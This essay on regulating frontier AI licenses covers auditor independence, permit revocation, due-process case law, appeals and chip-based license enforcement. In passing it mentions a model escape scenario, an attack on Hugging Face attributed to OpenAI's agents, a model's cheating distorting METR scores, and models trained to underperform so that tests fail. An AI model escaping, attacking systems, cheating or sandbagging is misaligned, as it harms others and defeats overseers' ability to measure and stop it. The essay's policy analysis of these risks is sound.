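*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) shows how much auditors' reports can depend on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. In a field experiment, the researchers had some auditors assigned to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about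 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Gujarat also had many auditors, whereas only a few organizations can test a frontier model. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the client doesn't control their fee.

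California's expert panel has proposed something similar. Jefferson Public Radio reports that state officials would consider assigning auditors to developers, and could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence or technical expertise. Assigning auditors would move the risk of unfairness back to the officials, who could send a lenient auditor to a developer they favor and a harsh one to a developer they dislike. Random assignment among qualified auditors would avoid this.

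### Permits that the next president can't cancel

Congress has just had to deal with fears in another field that officials will revoke permits for political reasons. In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a fully permitted offshore wind farm that was about 80 percent complete, and a federal judge let work resume a month later. The order gave investors in any large project reason to worry that a new administration might not honor a permit issued by the previous one.

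On December 1, 2026, the House passed a bill that rewrites much of environmental permitting law and sent it to President Trump, who supported it. The bill's most controversial provisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), limit the government's power to revoke permits granted by previous administrations. The bill also lets applicants sue if they believe discriminatory policies are delaying them.

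The bill concerns construction and energy projects, but a frontier AI law could borrow from both ideas. A right to sue over unequal treatment would have given Anthropic a direct way to ask why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Limits on revocation fit AI less well, because a pipeline's route and design are largely settled when it gets its permit, whereas people keep discovering what a model can do after its release. A law that made AI licenses hard to revoke would protect a developer from a vengeful president, but it would also hinder a regulator who had found a real danger.

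A legislature could separate the two by allowing revocation only for a breach or for facts that were unknown when the regulator granted the license. The regulator would have to publish those facts or, if they were secret, show them to a judge. A change of president would not be enough to justify revocation. The Fable order might have passed this test because Amazon's finding was new, but the government would have had to publish the finding or show it to a judge.

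### How to tell fair from unfair

One case isn't enough to show whether officials are biased. Suppose an official must suspend one of two equally dangerous models, one from a favored company and one from a disfavored company. An official who chose at random would suspend the disfavored company's model half the time. With ten comparable models, five from favored companies and five from disfavored ones, an official who suspended five at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five from disfavored companies.

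To build such a record, somebody would have to judge which cases were comparable. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that scores a bypass of a model's safeguards on four points:

- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

An independent panel could score each reported weakness on a scale like this without knowing the developer's name. If officials regularly suspended disfavored companies for weaknesses the panel scored as minor, but took no action over serious ones at other companies, that would be good evidence of persecution. If they spared the developers that lobbied hardest, that would suggest capture. Developers benefit from a scale that makes most weaknesses look minor, so they shouldn't decide its final form.

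The government's evaluation and its date would largely show whether officials acted fairly in issuing the Fable order. An evaluation finished before 5:21 p.m. on June 12 that compared Fable 5 with its rivals would support Kessler's account. If officials wrote it afterwards, or never tested another company's model, the critics' suspicions would look much more credible.

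## Which approach is faster, and what hearing is owed

The order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic no hearing, but it reached the company within hours of the first phone call. An official using his own judgment moved about as fast as any automatic trigger could have. Bank supervisors, who also had discretion, spent more than seven months drafting an agreement for Silicon Valley Bank. Discretion can be very fast or very slow, and a trigger is mainly meant to rule out the slow cases. But the fastest orders usually come without the hearing that the law would otherwise give a licensee.

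### Five steps from an event to a stop

For a license suspension to work, someone has to detect the event, report it to the regulator, establish the facts, order the developer to stop, and make sure it complies. An automatic trigger mainly shortens the time it takes to issue the order.

Suppose an escape takes 20 days to detect, three to report and 14 to investigate. A hesitant regulator then takes 30 days to issue an order, and the developer complies in one, for a total of 68 days. An automatic trigger would cut the total to 38 days, but a regulator that decided in two days would cut it to 40. If the developer's lawyers stretched the investigation from 14 days to 44 because the trigger depended on its result, the trigger would save no time compared with the hesitant regulator.

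A trigger can also shorten the investigation if it gives officials a simpler question to answer. Officials can find out whether an agent entered another company's system sooner than they can judge whether a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Most legal deadlines apply to incident reports. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the deadline depends on the type of harm. The shortest is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods begin only when the developer learns of the incident.

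| Step | Rule or event | Time allowed or taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event and establishing who was responsible | Hugging Face attack of July 11–13, 2026, which OpenAI attributed to its agents on July 20 | 9 days from the start of the attack |
| Reporting | California's SB 53 | 15 days in most cases |
| Reporting | New York's RAISE Act, and the FRONTIER Act if it passes | 72 hours |
| Reporting | EU code of practice, for the most urgent incidents | 48 hours |
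| Referring the matter for an order | FRONTIER Act, after an independent verifier finds an imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Ordering | FRONTIER Act, after a referral | No deadline |
| Complying | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12, 2026 | About 90 minutes |

Hugging Face began containing the July attack before it knew who was responsible, according to Spencer Fane. It disclosed the breach on July 16, but a regulator who read about it that day would not have known whose license to suspend. If OpenAI had used the full reporting period allowed by law, starting on July 20, its report would have arrived on July 23 under a 72-hour deadline or August 4 under a 15-day one. The attack had ended on July 13, so a legal order, whether triggered automatically or issued by an official, could only have helped prevent later attacks.

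### Notice and a chance to comply

Section 558(c) of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title sets the default procedure for suspending or revoking federal licenses. Before an agency starts proceedings, it must tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct may justify them. It must also give the licensee a chance to show that it is complying with the law, or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the licensee acted willfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

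For example, *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of the US firearms and explosives regulator (ATF), gives explosives licensees 15 days to respond to a notice before their license is revoked. To skip this step, an official must allege when revoking the license that the licensee acted willfully or that the public interest requires skipping it.

A second chance makes sense for misconduct, since a developer that skipped a test can still run it. If a developer has obeyed every condition but its model is dangerous, a second chance makes less sense because the developer has nothing to correct. The regulator would then have to rely on the safety exception.

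Section 558(c) also makes it harder to design a license that lapses by itself. If a licensee applies for renewal on time, its license for a continuing activity doesn't expire until the agency rules on the application. If Congress limited AI licenses to 90 days so that a model would shut down unless officials acted, a developer that applied on time could still keep its model running for as long as officials delayed. Congress could change this rule for AI licenses, but under the same title it would have to do so expressly.

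### The balancing test

Congress can't override the Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without due process of law. Justice Lewis Powell set out the modern test for what process is due in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, considered his written objections and stopped the payments. He could get a full hearing only afterwards, and the wait for a decision was then more than a year.

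The Supreme Court found this procedure adequate. Powell weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a further safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the safeguard

In 1970 the Court had required a hearing before officials could stop welfare payments. Powell distinguished that case partly because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on, and partly because welfare decisions often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. Disability decisions depended mainly on doctors' reports, which officials can judge on paper.

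A hypothetical calculation shows how the parts of the test interact, though courts don't reduce the test to a sum. Suppose 20 percent of suspensions would be mistaken, and each mistake would last 30 days and cost $10 million a day. A ten-day hearing would catch three-quarters of the mistakes. Holding it before the suspension would therefore save an average of $45 million per case (15 percent of $300 million). But in the other 80 percent of cases, a dangerous model would run for ten more days. The hearing should come first only if the expected harm from such a model is less than about $5.6 million a day.

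If just 2 percent of suspensions would be mistaken, the hearing should come before the suspension only if the model does less than about $460,000 of harm a day. A more reliable trigger therefore weakens the case for a hearing beforehand.

### Drivers who lost their licenses first

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dixon v. Love* (1977) concerned an Illinois truck driver who lost his license without a prior hearing after repeated traffic convictions. The statute allowed revocation if a driver's record showed "disrespect for the traffic laws", a vague standard. The official in charge had narrowed it by assigning points to each offense and requiring revocation after a third suspension in ten years.

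The Court upheld the revocation. Love didn't dispute his convictions and could have had a full hearing in court on each one, so at another hearing he could only have asked for leniency. The Court also praised the use of objective rules, which gave drivers clearer notice and treated similar drivers alike.

In a separate opinion in *Dixon v. Love*, Justice John Paul Stevens stressed that the Court had not rejected the lower court's view that the state couldn't revoke a license after a one-sided finding of "disrespect". An AI regulator could probably rely on *Dixon* if it revoked a license after three violations already proved in court, but it could not if it had decided, without hearing the developer, that a model posed an "unreasonable risk".

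In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's license for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test. Donald Montrym refused one after a collision. About twenty minutes later, after consulting a lawyer, he asked to take the test, but the police declined. A court dismissed the drunk-driving charge, but the state registrar still suspended his license because the law required it.

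The vote was five to four. The majority reasoned that the facts were simple, since police officers know whether they have arrested a driver and whether the driver has refused a test. A second person had to witness the refusal, and an officer who lied about it could face criminal penalties. Montrym could also have asked for a hearing at the registrar's office on the day he gave up his license. The majority added that a hearing before suspension would encourage drivers to refuse the test and then demand the hearing to delay it.

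Justice Potter Stewart pointed out in dissent that Montrym did dispute an important fact, whether the police had warned him of the penalty. Stewart also objected that the law punished drivers for not cooperating, rather than for driving drunk. But the Court kept to its approach in *Illinois v. Batchelder* (1983), holding that an officer reporting a refusal didn't even have to list the specific evidence that the driver had been drunk.

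The closest parallel in AI is a developer that refuses to admit inspectors. Officials can easily prove the refusal, and the developer can remove the reason for the suspension by letting them in. A hearing before the suspension would mostly give the developer more time to keep them out.

### A horse that failed a drug test

A failed capability test is more like the failed drug test in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). John Barchi trained a harness racehorse whose urine tested positive for a drug after a New York race in June 1976. He said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. Under the state's rules, officials presumed that a trainer had drugged the horse or failed to guard it unless he showed otherwise. They suspended Barchi for 15 days.

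In *Barry v. Barchi*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could suspend Barchi, a horse trainer, before a hearing, relying on the word of its testing official. But state law set no date for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide. A trainer could easily serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on whether it was deserved, and the Court held that this violated due process. Justice William Brennan, writing separately for four justices, said that a full hearing must come either before a suspension or immediately after it.

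A prompt hearing after a suspension reduces the need for one before it. In the example with 20 percent mistaken suspensions, suppose the ten-day hearing began on the day the license was suspended. The mistakes it caught would last ten days instead of 30. Suspending first would then be better if a dangerous model did more than about $1.9 million of harm a day, instead of $5.6 million.

Barchi had a constitutional right to this process because New York law didn't let officials suspend his license at will. They had to show that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had been at least careless. If Congress let a regulator revoke an AI license for any reason, a court might decide that the developer had no property right in the license. The developer could then have a weaker constitutional claim to a hearing than it would under a fixed list of grounds, although section 558(c) would still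 apply.

### Would a capability test qualify?

A capability test leaves much more open to dispute than a racing laboratory's drug test, which only has to establish whether a drug is present. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The developer and the regulator could agree on everything that happened in the test and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

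Congress might try to avoid the argument by making the score itself the ground for suspension, so that the only fact in dispute would be what the official laboratory had reported. But in *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that a state couldn't make a driver's suspension depend partly on fault and then refuse to consider fault at the hearing. If an AI law allowed suspension only for dangerous models, a developer could cite *Bell* to argue that the hearing must consider whether its model is dangerous, as well as the score.

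No court appears to have decided any of this for an AI license, but the older cases suggest roughly the following.

| Ground for suspension | What the developer could dispute | Hearing probably required |
|---|---|---|
| A third violation, after courts have confirmed all three | Little beyond clerical errors | None before suspension |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | Whether it refused, and whether they had a right to enter | A prompt hearing afterwards |
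| Failure of an official capability test | The tools, the scoring and whether the score shows danger | A prompt hearing after a short suspension, and a fuller one before revocation |
| An official's finding of "unreasonable risk" | Nearly everything | A hearing first, except in an emergency |

Courts could also demand more of the regulator because the stakes are higher. Barchi lost 15 days of work and Montrym faced 90 days without driving, but a frontier developer could lose its main source of revenue.

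The Supreme Court has long allowed governments to destroy spoiled food or seize mislabeled drugs first and hold the hearing later. An official who orders a stop because of an immediate danger can therefore also act before a hearing, whatever the ground for the order, so automatic triggers have less of a procedural advantage in an emergency. Their advantage is larger when there is no emergency, such as when a developer repeatedly breaks the rules.

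Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Authorities must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting against it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they can act first, but they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Unlike section 558(c), this rule has no exception for willful violations, so a company that deliberately broke the law would still get its ten days unless the matter was urgent.

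### While an appeal is pending

In the United States, challenging an agency's order in court doesn't normally suspend it. The developer has to ask for a stay, which would put the order on hold until the court decides. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges consider whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. Under EU law, too, a challenge doesn't suspend a measure unless the court orders it.

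A legislature can be stricter, as in Massachusetts, where an appeal couldn't delay a driver's suspension. During its own review, New York barred stays of suspensions for harness racing trainers but allowed them for thoroughbred trainers. The Supreme Court accepted the difference in *Barry* because legislators had concluded that harness racing needed stricter regulation.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a request for reconsideration wouldn't delay an order, and California's proposal would keep an order in force unless a judge suspended it. The FRONTIER Act would send all challenges to the federal district court in Washington, and a developer that defied an order in the meantime could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A provisional order under that bill would last no more than 45 days and could easily expire before a final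 judgment, so the court's ruling on whether to stay the order would often decide the case.

A simple trigger makes a stay harder to get. A developer that had refused to admit inspectors would struggle to show that it was likely to win its case, while one challenging an official's judgment could attack the evidence, the reasoning and the official's motives. If the trigger were a test that the developer disputed, both sides would bring experts, and a judge would have to make the assessment that legislators had hoped to avoid.

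### Carrying out the stop

If customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off quickly, as Anthropic did in June. Stopping a model that a company uses only internally means shutting down work on particular machines, and a regulator may not know which ones. If other people have copied the weights, the developer can't stop them from running the model.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using the chips themselves to enforce licenses. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. This processor could block very large computations unless the operator held an unexpired license. It could also require tests during training and stop the training if the model exceeded a set level of ability. If someone broke into the case, the device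 would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

The same hardware could support an automatic trigger, by stopping training at a fixed score, or regulator discretion, by requiring a license that officials can decline to renew. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups control the rules, from the chip's owner to several governments acting together.

But an expiring license can be a slow way to stop a model. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months to keep working. If licenses also lasted 90 days and the regulator revoked one at a random moment, the chips would run for another 45 days on average. Daily renewal would cut this to 12 hours, but then a one-day failure at the licensing office could stop every licensed data center in the country. Even 12 hours is much longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had to comply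 in June. The chips would be most useful against a developer that ignored an order.

They could also conflict with section 558(c). A chip would stop when its license expired, even if the developer had applied for renewal on time and the license legally continued. Officials would have to issue temporary renewals while they considered the application.

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their proposal was feasible, but several technical problems remained and early versions might be less secure. In April 2025, some chips already had part of the necessary encryption, but it didn't yet protect work spread across several chips, as frontier training is. No frontier data center appears to use license-controlled chips yet. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its products had no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers could exploit them.

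Better hardware wouldn't solve the measurement problem either. Petrie and colleagues say it is very difficult to design tests that still work when someone has trained a model to underperform.

### Timing the five steps

A regulator could run unannounced drills to find out how much time an automatic trigger would save. It would stage an escape at a developer and record when each of the five steps ended. If the order usually took ten days and the other four steps took five days altogether, a trigger could cut the total by two-thirds. If officials issued the order within hours but the developer took weeks to notice the escape, Congress would save more time by requiring better monitoring.

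The right hearing depends on how often suspensions are mistaken, and that rate is easy to misread. In *Mathews*, the parties cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those in one group of appeals. An AI regulator should therefore have an independent panel review every suspension, including those that developers don't appeal. If the panel found that almost none of the suspensions based on a particular test were mistaken, courts would have good reason to treat that test like Barchi's urine sample and let the regulator suspend first and hold a prompt hearing afterwards. If it found many mistakes, the developer would have a strong claim to a hearing before losing its license.
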